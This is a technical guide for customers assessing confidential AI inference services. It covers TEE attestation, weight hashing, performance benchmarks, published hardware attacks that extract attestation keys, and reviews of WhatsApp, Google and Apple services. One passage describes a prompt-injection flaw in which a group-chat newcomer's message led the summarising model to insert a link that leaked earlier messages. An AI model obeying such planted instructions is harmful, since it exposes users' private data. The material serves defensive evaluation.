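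Cohere also signs each policy release and records it in Rekor, a public transparency log. On AMD machines, the proxy installs only releases with a valid signature from this process. Cohere therefore can't give one customer a policy that approves prompt-copying software without leaving a public trace. NEAR AI gets a similar effect by recording every change to its software's hash on a public blockchain.

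Other large designs were harder to check in mid-2026. *OpenPcc* uses public material to compare Apple's, Google's and Anthropic's, and finds that an outsider could not rebuild any of them exactly. Apple puts its software images in a public log but releases only part of the source code. Google and Anthropic had published neither their programs nor the source code. Apple also makes the chips that produce its service's attestations, so its customers have no separate root of trust.

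Published software can also give the operator a way into the machine. In May 2026, *Is private inference real yet?* reported this problem in a group of models on the service RedPill. The machines started from a development version of the operating system, and a start-up script gave the operator a login with full administrator rights. Because the measurement included the script, the attestation was accurate. A customer who compared the measurement with the expected value would have found a match, and somebody had to read the script to see the problem.

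### Identify the model by a hash of its weights

A program's measurement may not identify the model it runs. If the program loads the weights from a separate disk after it starts, the same measured program can serve different models. The program can instead hash the weights as it loads them and include the hash in the signed report. Since the measurement identifies the program, the customer can check that the program computes the hash rather than copying a number from a settings file.

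Chantasantitam and colleagues built a system of this kind with Intel TDX and an NVIDIA H100. A program in the confidential VM hashes the model, the inputs and the outputs, adds the GPU's token, and has the CPU sign the result. The system added less than 11% to the running time of common operations.

For a model with downloadable weights, the customer can compute the expected hash from the developer's files. If the weights are secret, the developer can publish the hash without revealing them. The customer can then tell whether the service is running the same model that outside evaluators tested, or the one it used last month. The hashes must match exactly, and compressing a model to save memory changes its hash, even if the provider sells the result under the same name.

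On 5 May 2026, the hermes-agent client requested the model DeepSeek-V3.1, but the service silently substituted Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, according to *Is private inference real yet?*. The client detected the substitution by comparing the requested and reported model names. If the service had reported a false name, this check would have missed the substitution, but a hash of the weights would still have exposed it. Prem plans to let customers verify weights but does not offer this yet.

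### Apply the result to the example provider

Suppose the example provider opens an attested version of its programming interface, and the customer's client passes every check in the pseudocode.

This is strong evidence for sub-claim (a), that the service decrypts prompts only in a machine that staff cannot read. Only the attested VM holds the private key, so the provider's network and administrators handle only ciphertext. The evidence covers only the connections that the client checked. If another department calls the provider's ordinary interface, its prompts have no such protection. Prem, for example, sells a zero-retention mode with no TEE or attestation alongside its confidential mode. The customer should also ask whether the attested machine passes prompts to other machines. Many services put a gateway in front of the machines that run the models. If the gateway decrypts the prompts,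 the customer needs evidence about the gateway and every machine behind it.

The attestation is also reliable only if nobody has extracted the chip's signing key, because an attacker with the key can produce signatures indistinguishable from the chip's own, as Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) notes.

For sub-claim (b), attestation proves which code is running but not whether that code stores or forwards prompts. It makes a code review much more useful, though. Someone who reviews a release in February normally can't tell what the provider runs in June. With a reproducible build and a matching measurement, the customer can confirm in June that the machine still runs the reviewed code, although the reviewer may have missed a bug.

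The chip also can't protect data that leaves the TEE. If the program sends a search query to another company or writes an error message to an outside log, no attestation covers what happens to that data next. Some information never enters the TEE. Prem's gateway handles the time and size of each request, the customer's account key and the name of the model. Prem also says that attestation does not prove every detail of scheduling, load balancing or billing. The audit still has to cover staff conduct, sub-claim (d).

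Sub-claim (e), that the protection survives updates, depends on how the client extends its list of approved values. On AMD machines, Cohere's proxy can install any new policy that has the right signature. The service keeps running during updates, but prompts may reach a new version before anyone outside Cohere has looked at it. The hermes-agent client stops when NEAR AI's software changes and reconnects only after the client's maintainers have approved the new value. This is safer, but it can interrupt the service, and a provider that releases software every week, as Meta does, would give reviewers a lot of work.

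The example customer could combine the two by letting the client accept new releases automatically for ordinary prompts and requiring a person's approval for the most sensitive prompts. Either way, the customer should keep the attestation results so that, if a reviewer later finds a flaw in release 4.2, it can look up which prompts went to machines running that release.

### What confidential inference costs in speed

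Providers sometimes resist confidential computing because they expect it to slow their models down. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measured the effect on a machine with an Intel CPU and eight B200 GPUs. Each workload ran twice on that machine, once with confidential computing on and once with it off. Model sizes below are numbers of weights. The slowdown is the loss in output per second for inference and the increase in time per step for training.

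| Model | GPUs | Conditions | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion | 4 | 1,024 tokens in, 2,048 out, 32 requests at once | 1.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion | 8 | Same | about 3% |
| MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion | 8 | 1,024 tokens in, 256 out, 32 requests at once | 14% |
| MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion | 8 | 32,768 tokens in, 2,048 out, 16 requests at once | None measurable |
| Qwen2.5-72B, 72 billion | 1 | Patched software, 1,024 tokens in, 256 out | Under 1% |
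| Qwen3-8B, 8 billion | 1 | Unpatched software, 16 to 64 requests at once | 34–39% |
| Training a 41-billion model | 8 | 16-bit numbers | 13% |
| Training a 43-billion model | 8 | Split by expert across the GPUs | 11% |

MiniMax-M2.7 is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only a small part of its weights, about 6 billion, for each token. A model that uses all its weights for every token might give different results on several GPUs.

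Most of the cost comes from communication, since the GPU's arithmetic is almost as fast as before. Every command from the CPU to the GPU now travels over an encrypted channel and takes about 15.7 microseconds, up from 3.45. In one test with a 9-billion-weight model, the software sent about 185 commands for each round of new tokens. The expected delay is therefore

185 × (15.7 − 3.45) ≈ 2,270 microseconds, or about 2.3 milliseconds.

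Asad and Grunseid found that confidential computing added 2.28 milliseconds to the 4.51 measured without it. Software can avoid most of this added time by bundling many commands into one. The worst results in the table come from a related problem in unpatched software, which makes the GPU wait while the system copies each finished token back to the CPU. A patch lets the GPU keep working during the copy.

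Encrypted links between GPUs add a second overhead, mostly while the model reads the prompt. A long answer spreads this overhead over more tokens, which explains why the loss fell from 14% to a few percent as answers grew longer. A provider whose customers want one-word classifications will therefore lose more performance than one whose customers want reports.

The authors work for Confidential.ai, a company that sells confidential computing and benefits from a low figure. The numbers are still fairly credible because the authors used paired runs and published the bad results. They assumed the security held and did not measure how long attestation or starting a confidential VM takes. *OpenPcc* reports that attestation added a few milliseconds per request on an older H100 GPU running an 8-billion-weight model, when the gateway reused a recent signed result.

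A provider that quotes a 30% or 40% slowdown for confidential inference on this hardware may be running unpatched software. The slowdown is a weak reason to refuse confidential inference to customers who want long answers. A limited supply of suitable machines may be a better one. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* that OpenAI is still expanding its confidential computing capacity.

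### Services that offer attestation in late 2026

Besides Cohere and Prem, several smaller companies sell inference that lets customers do the verification. Phala's *Private Inference* describes a client library that checks a fresh Intel TDX report on the customer's computer. Tinfoil's client libraries run checks automatically, and Chutes documents a TEE mode that uses Intel TDX and NVIDIA's confidential computing. *Don’t Trust, Verify* explains that io.net publishes the source code of the program that produces its attestation reports. Alibaba Cloud offers confidential inference in China and publishes its client software, according to Gu and colleagues.

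These services differ in what they let the customer check, so the most useful first question differs too.

| Service | Protection it documents | What to ask first |
|---|---|---|
| Cohere | AMD SEV-SNP or Intel TDX, with NVIDIA GPUs | Has an outsider rebuilt the software and obtained the same measurements? |
| Prem | AMD SEV-SNP or Intel TDX, with NVIDIA GPUs | Which measurements should the client approve? |
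| Phala | Intel TDX, with the service's connection key bound to the report | Has the customer entered the approved software hashes? Without them, the client can't confirm the release. |
| Tinfoil | TEEs, with automatic checks in the client | Which releases does the client accept without asking? |
| Chutes | Intel TDX with NVIDIA GPUs | Does the evidence include the GPU's result? The registry found it missing for models that RedPill served through Chutes. |
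| io.net | NVIDIA GPU report, and a CPU report "when available" | Is there a CPU report? Without one, the host may read prompts before they reach the GPU. |
| Alibaba Cloud | Confidential VMs behind a gateway | Does the client encrypt prompts so that the gateway can't read them? |

A service can document attestation and still fail to provide it on a given day. When *Is private inference real yet?* tested models from NEAR AI, RedPill, Tinfoil and Venice in May 2026, several returned errors or no evidence. The customer's client software should treat a missing report as a failed check, and the customer should decide in advance whether staff may switch to an ordinary service during an outage.

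A company with spare engineers can build its own service on rented hardware. Google Cloud rents confidential VMs with Blackwell GPUs, and one customer, Vertebrae, says it chose them because it needed signed evidence for both the CPU and the GPU. *Introducing OpenPCC* (Mortensen, 2025) presents an open standard and a free, working implementation from Confident Security. The software also hides who sent each request. The academic *OpenPcc* is a different project.

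Among the largest providers, Apple, Google and Meta run TEE-based services for consumers. Anthropic has published a design for confidential inference, but a design gives customers nothing to verify. OpenAI is still testing Private Inference, which uses what the company calls "attested confidential environments", according to Faisal. Customers who join the test should ask for the client's verification code, the approved measurements and the source behind them. If OpenAI does not supply these, its description of the service is a self-report, like its promise of zero data retention.

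## Allow for attacks on the hardware

The checks in the pseudocode are reliable only if nobody has extracted the chip's signing key. In autumn 2025, academic researchers extracted such keys from Intel servers with equipment costing less than $1,000. They needed physical access to a server, so the value of an attestation now depends partly on sub-claim (c), that nobody physically tampers with the machine.

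### Why encrypted memory still leaks

A TEE's data sits mostly in memory modules outside the processor and travels to and from them over wires called the memory bus. The processor encrypts the data before it leaves the chip. On current servers this encryption is deterministic. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) explains that the ciphertext depends only on the key, the data and the memory address, so the same data at the same address always turns into the same ciphertext.

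If a program keeps a single answer, "yes" or "no", at a fixed address, an attacker watching the bus sees only two ciphertexts there. They can't decrypt either, but they can tell when the answer changes, and if they learn which ciphertext means "yes", they can read the answer from then on. Any data with few possible values leaks in the same way. Cryptographic keys are at risk because software often processes a key in small pieces that each have few possible values.

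Encryption that changes with every write would hide these repeats. Intel's older SGX chips for personal computers worked this way, but Intel discontinued them, partly for performance reasons. *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, reports that Intel gave up this protection on servers to raise the limit on encrypted memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte. A server that runs large AI models needs far more than 512 megabytes, so it can't use the old design.

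### WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail

All three attacks use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and the rest of the machine.

| Attack | Memory and processors | Equipment cost | What the researchers showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap, September 2025 | DDR4; Intel SGX on third-generation Xeon | Under $1,000 | They took an attestation key and forged SGX reports |
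| Battering RAM, September 2025 | DDR4; Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP | Under €50 | They redirected memory addresses to reach protected data |
| TEE.fail, October 2025 | DDR5; Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP on Zen 5 | Under $1,000 | They took an attestation key from a fully patched Intel machine, and signing keys from an AMD confidential VM |

Battering RAM changes the traffic that WireTap and TEE.fail only read. According to The Hacker News (2025), its interposer behaves normally at first and later redirects protected addresses to locations the attacker controls. The researchers' university, KU Leuven, warns that maintenance staff or a government could carry out the attack without leaving a trace. The same team had broken AMD's protection a year earlier with BadRAM. AMD and Intel responded with software fixes, which Battering RAM bypasses.

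TEE.fail matters most to buyers of confidential inference, because it works on the DDR5 servers that run Intel TDX. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and the Xeon 6 as affected. Chuang and colleagues say their results affect nearly all server TEEs on sale at the time. The equipment for the attack is within a hobbyist's budget. An earlier estimate had put the cost of equipment for such attacks at about $170,000, and some companies had dismissed them as laboratory exercises on that basis. TEE.fail also requires control of the server's operating system, which the machine's operator already has.

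It is also quick. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 assessment by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, estimates that it takes about 15 minutes, compared with 45 for WireTap. A technician replacing a faulty part could easily spend that long at a server.

### How a stolen key defeats the checks

Suppose the example provider is dishonest. It buys one current Intel server, steals the server's attestation key, and then answers its customers from ordinary machines. When a customer's client sends a nonce, the provider writes its own report containing the nonce, the approved measurement, a statement that debug mode is off, and the hash of its own encryption key. It signs the report with the stolen key, and the signature traces back to Intel because Intel certified that key. The firmware version also passes, because the key came from a machine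 with Intel's best status, "UpToDate".

The GPU checks don't catch a forged CPU report. Chuang and colleagues presented a genuine, validly signed NVIDIA report from a different computer as if it came from their own. Normally the program in the confidential VM would refuse a GPU that fails the checks, but here no such VM existed, and the CPU report attesting to one was forged. The team did this with two applications built on dstack, the software behind Phala's service, including a front end for a language model. Both passed Intel's and NVIDIA's checks while running outside any TEE.

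The attacker can use any server of a suitable model, including their own, so they don't need physical access to the machine that the customer thinks it is using. An outsider would also have to redirect the customer's traffic, as in the relay attack, but a dishonest provider already receives it.

AMD's chips resisted this attack somewhat better. Sakurai notes that Intel's chips keep their attestation keys in main memory, where an interposer can expose them. On AMD's Zen 5 chips, TEE.fail instead extracted keys belonging to software inside a confidential VM. AMD had recently added a feature that hides a VM's ciphertext from the hypervisor, but it doesn't hide the signals on the memory bus. An attacker using this method needs physical access to the server that handles the customer's data, which is harder to get than a server of the same model. If the attacker extracted the VM's prompt-decryption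 key this way, they could read the customer's prompts.

### The manufacturers' reply

Neither AMD nor Intel plans to fix this. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. Intel likewise said that WireTap and Battering RAM fall outside what it protects against, and declined to list them in the public catalogue of security flaws. It took the same position on TEE.fail. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has also indicated that no update can change how its current processors encrypt memory.

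Intel recommends a memory integrity mode against attacks like Battering RAM. The mode detects altered memory, so it should do little against an attacker who only reads memory, as in TEE.fail. It is available on fifth-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors, but Intel describes Battering RAM as specific to the third generation. Owners of the machines on which researchers demonstrated the attack therefore can't turn the mode on.

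The security expert Bruce Schneier rejects the manufacturers' defence. In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), he writes that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". In the manufacturers' favour, they had published these limits years before the attacks. Their encryption also stops simpler physical attacks, such as removing the memory and analysing it elsewhere (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025, *Proof of Cloud*).

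Schneier is right about how the products are sold, though. The Confidential Computing Consortium's definition, which Meta cites, includes the building's owner among the parties a TEE keeps out, even though the owner can open the server at any time. A provider who uses that definition is promising more than Intel or AMD does. The exclusion of physical attacks matters little to a customer who trusts the cloud operator's guards and is mainly worried about remote administrators. But for a customer who wants protection from the operator itself, "out of scope" means that the chip doesn't provide it.

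### Attacks through software alone

Other attacks need no access to the building, and manufacturers can often patch them. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) reviews several on AMD's chips. RMPocalypse (2025) exploited a gap during start-up that let a malicious hypervisor tamper with the table that records which VM owns each page of memory. StackWarp (2026) used a flaw in how processor cores share certain circuits to corrupt data inside a confidential VM or take over its program. AMD fixed such flaws with updates that also raised the version numbers in its attestation reports.

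A patch shows up in the attestation because the version number helps determine the signing key. Each AMD chip contains a secret root seed. For a component with version number v, between 0 and 255, the chip derives a secret by applying a one-way hash function H repeatedly:

secret(v) = H applied (255 − v) times to the root seed

Version 11 gets the result of 244 hashes, and version 10 gets the result of 245. Version 11 can therefore compute version 10's secret by hashing once more, but version 10 can't compute version 11's because the hash can't be reversed. The real procedure repeats this for several pieces of firmware and then derives the signing key. AMD certifies a separate public key for each combination of versions.

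Suppose version 10 has a flaw that version 11 fixes. An administrator can reinstall version 10 and exploit the flaw, but the machine can then sign only as version 10 or older, so a client that requires at least version 11 will refuse it. The patch doesn't protect clients that still accept version 10, so the customer has to raise the minimum version whenever a relevant fix comes out.

The scheme fails if someone obtains the root seed. Shen and Qin did so in 2026, using only software, on AMD's EPYC Milan, the first generation of chips with SEV-SNP. A flaw in start-up code permanently built into the chip let them run their own code on its security processor, and they then recovered the seed. With it, they could forge a report for any firmware version, including versions AMD has yet to release.

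AMD replied that no action was necessary because the attack depends on an earlier flaw that it had already disclosed. But AMD's protection against that flaw relied on customers checking the firmware version, and the stolen seed makes that check useless. A cautious customer should have its client refuse Milan chips. Shen and Qin demonstrated the attack only on Milan, so it doesn't justify refusing newer AMD processors.

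Some software attacks don't involve the firmware version. In one, called BadAML, the host inserts code into a confidential VM through the hardware description tables it supplies at start-up. If the measurement leaves out these tables, the attestation will look normal. The Ritual engineer reports that Google Cloud publishes no signed reference values for the tables. The customer should ask whether the measurement covers them and what the expected values are.

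### Revoking keys and refusing old firmware

If a manufacturer learns that someone has stolen a key, it can revoke the key's certificate, and clients that check the revocation list will then reject reports signed with that key. But the manufacturer may never find out if the thief uses the key sparingly. Sakurai warns that even after someone reports the theft, the manufacturer may take time to act.

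Operators of Intel machines can also perform a factory reset, which gives a machine a new identity. If customers then accept only the new identity, keys stolen earlier stop working. This is useful when a company buys a used server or suspects that somebody opened one, but it doesn't stop a thief from returning to steal the new keys.

Refusing old firmware protects against RMPocalypse and StackWarp but not against TEE.fail, which extracted keys from fully updated machines. The customer should still apply both measures, because they cost very little and there are probably more remote attackers than people who can bring a circuit board into a data centre.

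### Proof of which data centre holds the machine

An attacker with a stolen key can be anywhere, so several projects aim to prove where the attested chip is. Most rely on the unique identifier that every server chip has, which appears in its attestation report or in the manufacturer's certificate. The organisation that runs the machine signs a statement that the chip with this identifier belongs to it, and the client checks that the identifier matches the one in the attestation.

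Checking the chip's identifier against cloud operators' signed statements works even when the report is forged. The manufacturer's certificate ties each key to its chip, so a key stolen from a machine in someone's basement still carries that machine's identifier, and no reputable cloud operator will have signed a statement for that chip. Sakurai built a tool that makes this comparison for both Intel and AMD chips. It added only about five milliseconds to verifying an Intel report.

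Intel's version is called Platform Ownership Endorsements. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026), a draft standard from July 2026, describes a signed statement that a given Intel machine belongs to a named owner. Intel has also released a first version of a tool that extracts the identifiers (Benny_Intel, *Platform Ownership Endorsements*). Owners don't have to take part. AMD's arrangement is narrower. It gives registered cloud companies their own signing keys, so that a report shows which company the machine belongs to.

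Cloud operators differ in whether they certify that a confidential VM is running in their cloud. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* found that Microsoft's Azure signs a certificate to show this, while Google Cloud had no equivalent for its ordinary confidential VMs. Google publishes the firmware for these VMs, and an engineer points out that he could run it in his basement and get an attestation that looked just like Google's. Google was reportedly working on a way to link the attestation to its own machines, so customers should ask whether it now exists.

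Two projects are called "Proof of Cloud". The research design by Rezabek and colleagues requires a separate security chip on the server's motherboard, certified by the cloud operator, to confirm that the confidential VM runs on the same machine. This adds a second root of trust, along with any weaknesses of that chip. The team measured about half a second to read a signed statement from the chip.

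The Proof of Cloud Alliance instead keeps a shared registry of chips and their locations. Its members include companies that don't fully trust one another, and adding a machine takes a majority vote. When the Ritual engineer assessed the alliance, only its first level was working, in which people visit a machine and confirm that a given provider controls it. The public couldn't yet search the registry. Sending people to check every processor would also be impractical for a large cloud.

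These proofs narrow down who could have attacked the machine, but they don't exclude the operator. Rezabek and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the data centre as a neutral third party, because they assume it would lose more in reputation than it could gain by attacking its own customers. That assumption is reasonable for a large cloud company that rents machines to thousands of customers, but much less so if the AI provider owns the data centre, because the company that signs the statement is then the one the customer wanted to exclude.

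Chuang and colleagues suggest that users accept only processors on a list of those known to be in secure places. This has the same problem if the example provider draws up the list, because it can include the server from which it stole the key. The list should come from the cloud operator or from an auditor who has seen the machines.

Software attacks also weaken these proofs. An administrator could extract the root seed from an EPYC Milan server without taking it out of the operator's data centre, so the signed statement about its location would still be true.

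### Inspect the building and its records

Physical security is the only real protection against someone who can legitimately enter the data centre. Large cloud companies take it seriously. The Ritual engineer describes armed guards, biometric locks, constant surveillance and six layers of access control at Google's sites. These measures would make it hard for a stranger to get in and attach an interposer.

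An auditor who visits can check that these barriers exist, but looking inside a few servers is weak evidence that no key has been stolen, because a thief needs the interposer in place only briefly and the key keeps working after he removes it. Records covering the whole year are better evidence. The auditor can compare the log of who opened each cabinet with the list of approved repairs, then check a sample of both against camera footage. The auditor should ask about unexplained outages, such as one server going offline for 20 minutes at 3 a.m., and about what happens to machines before they arrive and after they leave, since somebody could steal a key during delivery or from a server sold second-hand.

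Neither inspection nor proof of location helps much if a government secretly orders the operator to cooperate. A court could forbid the operator to tell its customers. The order might also go to the chip manufacturer, which, according to Sakurai, knows the attestation keys or the secrets from which the chip derives them. Dionna Glaze, who worked on Google's firmware transparency before leaving for Apple, thinks it is a mistake to expect confidential computing to remove all need to trust the operator. Glaze sees its purpose as making forced disclosure of customers' data too expensive. On that view, a hardware guarantee can be worth paying for even though it doesn't make disclosure impossible.

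### Which attackers the hardware excludes

How much of the example claim the hardware supports depends on whether the attacker can reach the machine.

| Attacker | Does attestation exclude this attacker? | What else the customer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Remote administrator, or an intruder with the same rights | Yes, unless the chip or its firmware has an exploitable flaw | A strict minimum version, and refusal of EPYC Milan |
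| Someone who removes memory modules and reads them elsewhere | Largely | Ordinary site security |
| Owner of a similar server elsewhere who can redirect the customer's traffic | No | The cloud operator's signed statement that the chip is in its fleet |
| Technician at the data centre | No | Guards, access records and an auditor who checks them |
| The cloud operator itself, willingly or under a secret order | No | Trust in the operator, or a different place to run the model |

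Sub-claim (c) therefore rests mainly on evidence from outside the chip. If the example provider rents its machines from a large cloud company, the provider's staff normally have no physical access to them, and a signed statement from the cloud company would show that the attested chip is in its fleet. Sub-claim (c) then depends on the cloud company's technicians, so the customer needs that company's audit report for the data centre that houses the machines, including tests of physical access that cover 2027.

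If the provider owns the data centre, its technicians can reach the machines, and no statement the provider signs about its chips can settle whether they tampered with one. The customer can ask for an independent inspection of the site. Without an inspection, the customer should rewrite the claim to cover only people who have no physical access to the machines.

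## Look for independent reviews of attested services

Even if nobody tampers with the machine, attestation only identifies the software a provider is running, so a reviewer has to judge whether that software is secure. If the reviewer publishes the measurement of the version they examined, customers can compare it with the attested one to check that the provider still runs that version.

Two large consumer services have detailed public reviews. Trail of Bits and NCC Group each reviewed WhatsApp's Private Processing, and NCC Group also reviewed Google's Private AI Compute, which handles requests too demanding for a phone. Apple has let outside researchers examine the software of its equivalent service, Private Cloud Compute.

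### Who reviewed what

*Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) describes Trail of Bits' work. NCC Group's two reports are *Security and Privacy Assessment* (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues, 2025), on WhatsApp, and *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025), on Google.

| | Hess and colleagues | Bakos Lang and colleagues | Anderson and colleagues |
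|---|---|---|---|
| Service | WhatsApp Private Processing | WhatsApp message summaries | Google Private AI Compute |
| Who paid | Meta | Meta | Google |
| Time | 12 engineer-weeks, February 2025 | 115 person-days, first half of 2025 | 100 person-days, April to September 2025, plus the write-up within that total |
| Access | All source code, documents and running machines | Source code, with some tests in development environments | Documents and selected code, with some settings shown by screen share |
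| Findings | 8 high, 4 medium, 4 low, 12 informational | 3 medium, 14 low, 4 informational | 3 medium, 4 low, 4 informational |
| Final status | 16 resolved, 4 partly resolved, 8 unresolved | 16 fixed, 1 not fixed, 4 accepted as risks | All 11 "Reported", with no retest |

In each case the company under review hired the reviewers, with the usual conflict of interest.

### Flaws that a valid attestation did not reveal

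Several of the flaws in WhatsApp's service would have let an insider read messages on a machine that still passed the phone's checks. For example, the machine loaded a settings file that its measurement didn't cover. Trail of Bits explains that an insider could have used this file to load an extra program that copied every message to a secret server, without changing the measurement the phone checked. Meta now accepts only a fixed list of settings, limits each to 50 characters, and rejects characters that could be used to insert a command.

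The measurement also left out the tables that describe the hardware to the operating system, the same weakness that BadAML exploits. A malicious host could have used these tables to add a fake device with permission to read protected memory. Meta wrote a new start-up program that checks the tables against a hash, and the measurement now covers that hash.

Three other flaws, which Meta fixed, were in the verification itself. The phone took the firmware version from the attestation report, which compromised firmware can falsify, when it should have checked the version against AMD's certificate. The report contained no nonce, which left the service open to replay attacks. The machines running the language models didn't check the attestation of their own GPUs.

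Better checks on the phone could have caught the false version number and the reused report, but not the unmeasured settings file or hardware tables.

### The same flaw with two severity ratings

Bakos Lang and colleagues appear to have found the same settings file, since they describe the same fix. They thought the risk was unnoticed changes to network addresses and port numbers, and rated it low. Hess and colleagues realised that the file could load malicious code and rated the flaw high. The two teams also disagreed about the firmware version check, which Bakos Lang and colleagues rated low and Hess and colleagues rated high.

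Trail of Bits wasn't always the stricter firm. Both teams noticed that approved software images never expired. Bakos Lang and colleagues rated the problem medium severity because an attacker could keep running an old image with a known flaw, while Hess and colleagues at Trail of Bits listed it as informational.

A customer comparing two providers should therefore check what an attacker could have done with each finding and whether the reviewers tested the fix, rather than count the high-severity findings. The disagreement over the settings file is also a good reason to hire a second firm.

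Bakos Lang and colleagues also found a flaw unrelated to attestation, which affected the approved software even on a genuine machine. A new member of a group chat could send a message containing instructions for the model. The model might then add a link to another member's summary, and clicking the link would leak earlier messages that the newcomer had never seen. Meta fixed this flaw too.

### What remained open at WhatsApp

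Trail of Bits wrote in its 2026 summary that Meta had patched the vulnerabilities that compromised WhatsApp's privacy model, but in the full report, Hess and colleagues marked two of the eight high-severity findings as only partly resolved.

One finding was that phones couldn't verify whether the chip signing the attestation belonged to Meta. Meta now detects unexpected changes to its machines' hardware identifiers and publishes a hash of each chip's certificate. Outsiders still can't tell where a chip is or whether someone has tampered with it. Bakos Lang and colleagues considered physical attacks improbable, but only if Meta verified that every chip was its own. Their finding on this subject was the only one they left marked "Not Fixed".

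The other was that outsiders couldn't rebuild the software images from public source code. Meta replied that it was working towards this.

The transparency log also didn't appear to use the linked hashes that let outsiders detect a removed or altered entry, according to Bakos Lang and colleagues. Cloudflare signed and published the approved releases, and users had to trust it to keep an honest list. Meta told Hess and colleagues that an attack would require two companies to collude, and that later versions would allow cryptographic verification.

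The reviews are also old. After the fixes, the main software images expired after three weeks, so phones no longer accept any image that the reviewers examined in early 2025. Meta has changed the service since then too, so some of the reviewers' assumptions may no longer hold. For example, Bakos Lang and colleagues accepted unencrypted links between GPUs because each model ran on a single GPU, but warned that spreading a model over several could expose its data to a physical attacker.

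Hess and colleagues recommended that Meta promise to publish each new image within a fixed time. If Meta has to keep an image secret for longer, for instance while it fixes a vulnerability, an independent reviewer should examine the changes and publish a conclusion. A customer could ask any provider of an attested service for the same promise.

### Google's service depends on Google's own checks

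Phones using Private AI Compute rely on Google's systems to verify the server's attestation rather than verifying it themselves. They encrypt data to a public key built into their software, and a Google system called Keystore holds the matching private key. Keystore decrypts data only for a server with an authorisation token from Borg Prime, which manages tasks across Google's network. Borg Prime checks the server's attestation before issuing the token.

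Anderson and colleagues conclude that this gives users strong protection against a rogue administrator. It does not protect them from Google "as a whole organization", which could make Borg Prime approve a server that copies their data. The researchers consider some power of this kind unavoidable, since Google also designs the AI chips. The design could support a claim that no single employee can read prompts, but not a claim that Google as a company can't.

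The reviewers also found a weakness in the attestation function that checks whether an encrypted connection belongs to the attested machine. If no attestation had succeeded, the function had nothing to check and reported success. Other code should have prevented this, so the reviewers called the function fragile but did not count it among the 11 findings.

The review excluded the AMD-based platform that runs the protected servers. Some of its evidence was also limited. The reviewers lacked permission to test how Google handles crash records, so they watched by screen share as Google crashed three programs and showed that none produced a memory dump. They couldn't confirm Google's statement that only those three programs handle raw user data.

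Google writes in its description of the service that an external auditor "has validated that our system design meets strict privacy and security guidelines". That is a reasonable summary of the reviewers' opinion of the design, but it omits the excluded platform and the missing retest. Google told the reviewers that it had fixed some problems and was working on others. It also planned to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence. At the time of the review, only Google and auditors it gave access to could verify the running software.

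### Apple's invitation to researchers

In October 2024, Apple released tools that let anyone with a suitable Mac study Private Cloud Compute. Researchers can download the program files of each release, check the transparency log, run and modify a release in a virtual machine, and send prompts to demonstration models (Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*). Apple also published the source code of some components, including those that check attestations and filter logs, according to SecurityWeek. The licence permits use only for analysis, according to AppleInsider's *Apple offers Private Cloud Compute up for a security probe*. Apple offers up to $1 million for a serious flaw (TechRadar's *Apple opens up Private Cloud Compute to security researchers*).

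Apple doesn't choose who accepts its invitation to inspect its code or how long they spend, which removes some of the problems with a paid review. However, nobody has to accept. A commissioned reviewer also reports which parts the team examined. Without such a report, a lack of reported bugs may mean that the code is sound or that few people studied it. Customers should look for published work by named researchers before giving the invitation much weight.

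### Run the audit itself inside a TEE

An outside test of an AI model normally requires one side to reveal a secret. Either the provider gives the auditor the weights, or the auditor sends the test questions to the provider, which could then train the model on them. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, propose a way for both sides to keep their secrets:

1. The auditor and a regulator agree on a test program and its data.
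2. A TEE starts from a public software image, creates a key pair, and publishes an attestation that contains the public key.
3. The provider and the auditor each verify the attestation. The provider then encrypts the model to that key, and the auditor encrypts the test.
4. The TEE decrypts both and runs the test in a sealed-off area, so that neither side's code can interfere with the rest of the system.
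5. The TEE releases one overall result. The chip signs a statement that ties this result to hashes of the model, the test program and the data, and the statement goes into a transparency log.
6. When a customer later uses the model, another TEE checks that its hash matches the audited one. The customer receives a signed statement linking the prompt, the answer and the audit result.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, a type of TEE without GPU support. They ran a Llama model with 8 billion weights, compressed to save memory, on 500 prompts from each of three standard tests.

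| Set-up | Cost per 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|
| TEE, 4 processor cores | $5.80 |
| No TEE, 4 processor cores | $2.61 |
| No TEE, 8 processor cores, same hourly price as the TEE machine | $3.01 |
| No TEE, GPU, uncompressed model | $0.12 |

The TEE cost 2.2 times as much as the same number of cores without it ($5.80 against $2.61). It ran about 10% slower, so most of the extra cost came from having to rent a larger machine. The TEE cost about 48 times as much as a GPU without one ($5.80 against $0.12). Schnabl and colleagues put the prototype's cost at 21.7 times the GPU's, but that figure uses the $2.61 cost of the ordinary processor without the TEE.

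Most of this gap comes from using a CPU instead of a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expected a version on GPUs with confidential computing to cost as little as five times the ordinary price, and the Blackwell measurements suggest that the computation itself could cost much less than that.

A customer should check which version of the model the audit result describes. The protocol lets a provider audit a compressed model and deploy the full one, on the assumption that the two behave similarly. The compressed model scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test in the TEE, while the full model scored 58.9% on the GPU.

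These tests measure a model's behaviour and don't show who can read prompts. The same method could perhaps let an auditor run a private analysis on a provider's secret source code or access records. The signed result would prove that the analysis ran on the files the provider loaded, but a dishonest provider could remove incriminating records first.

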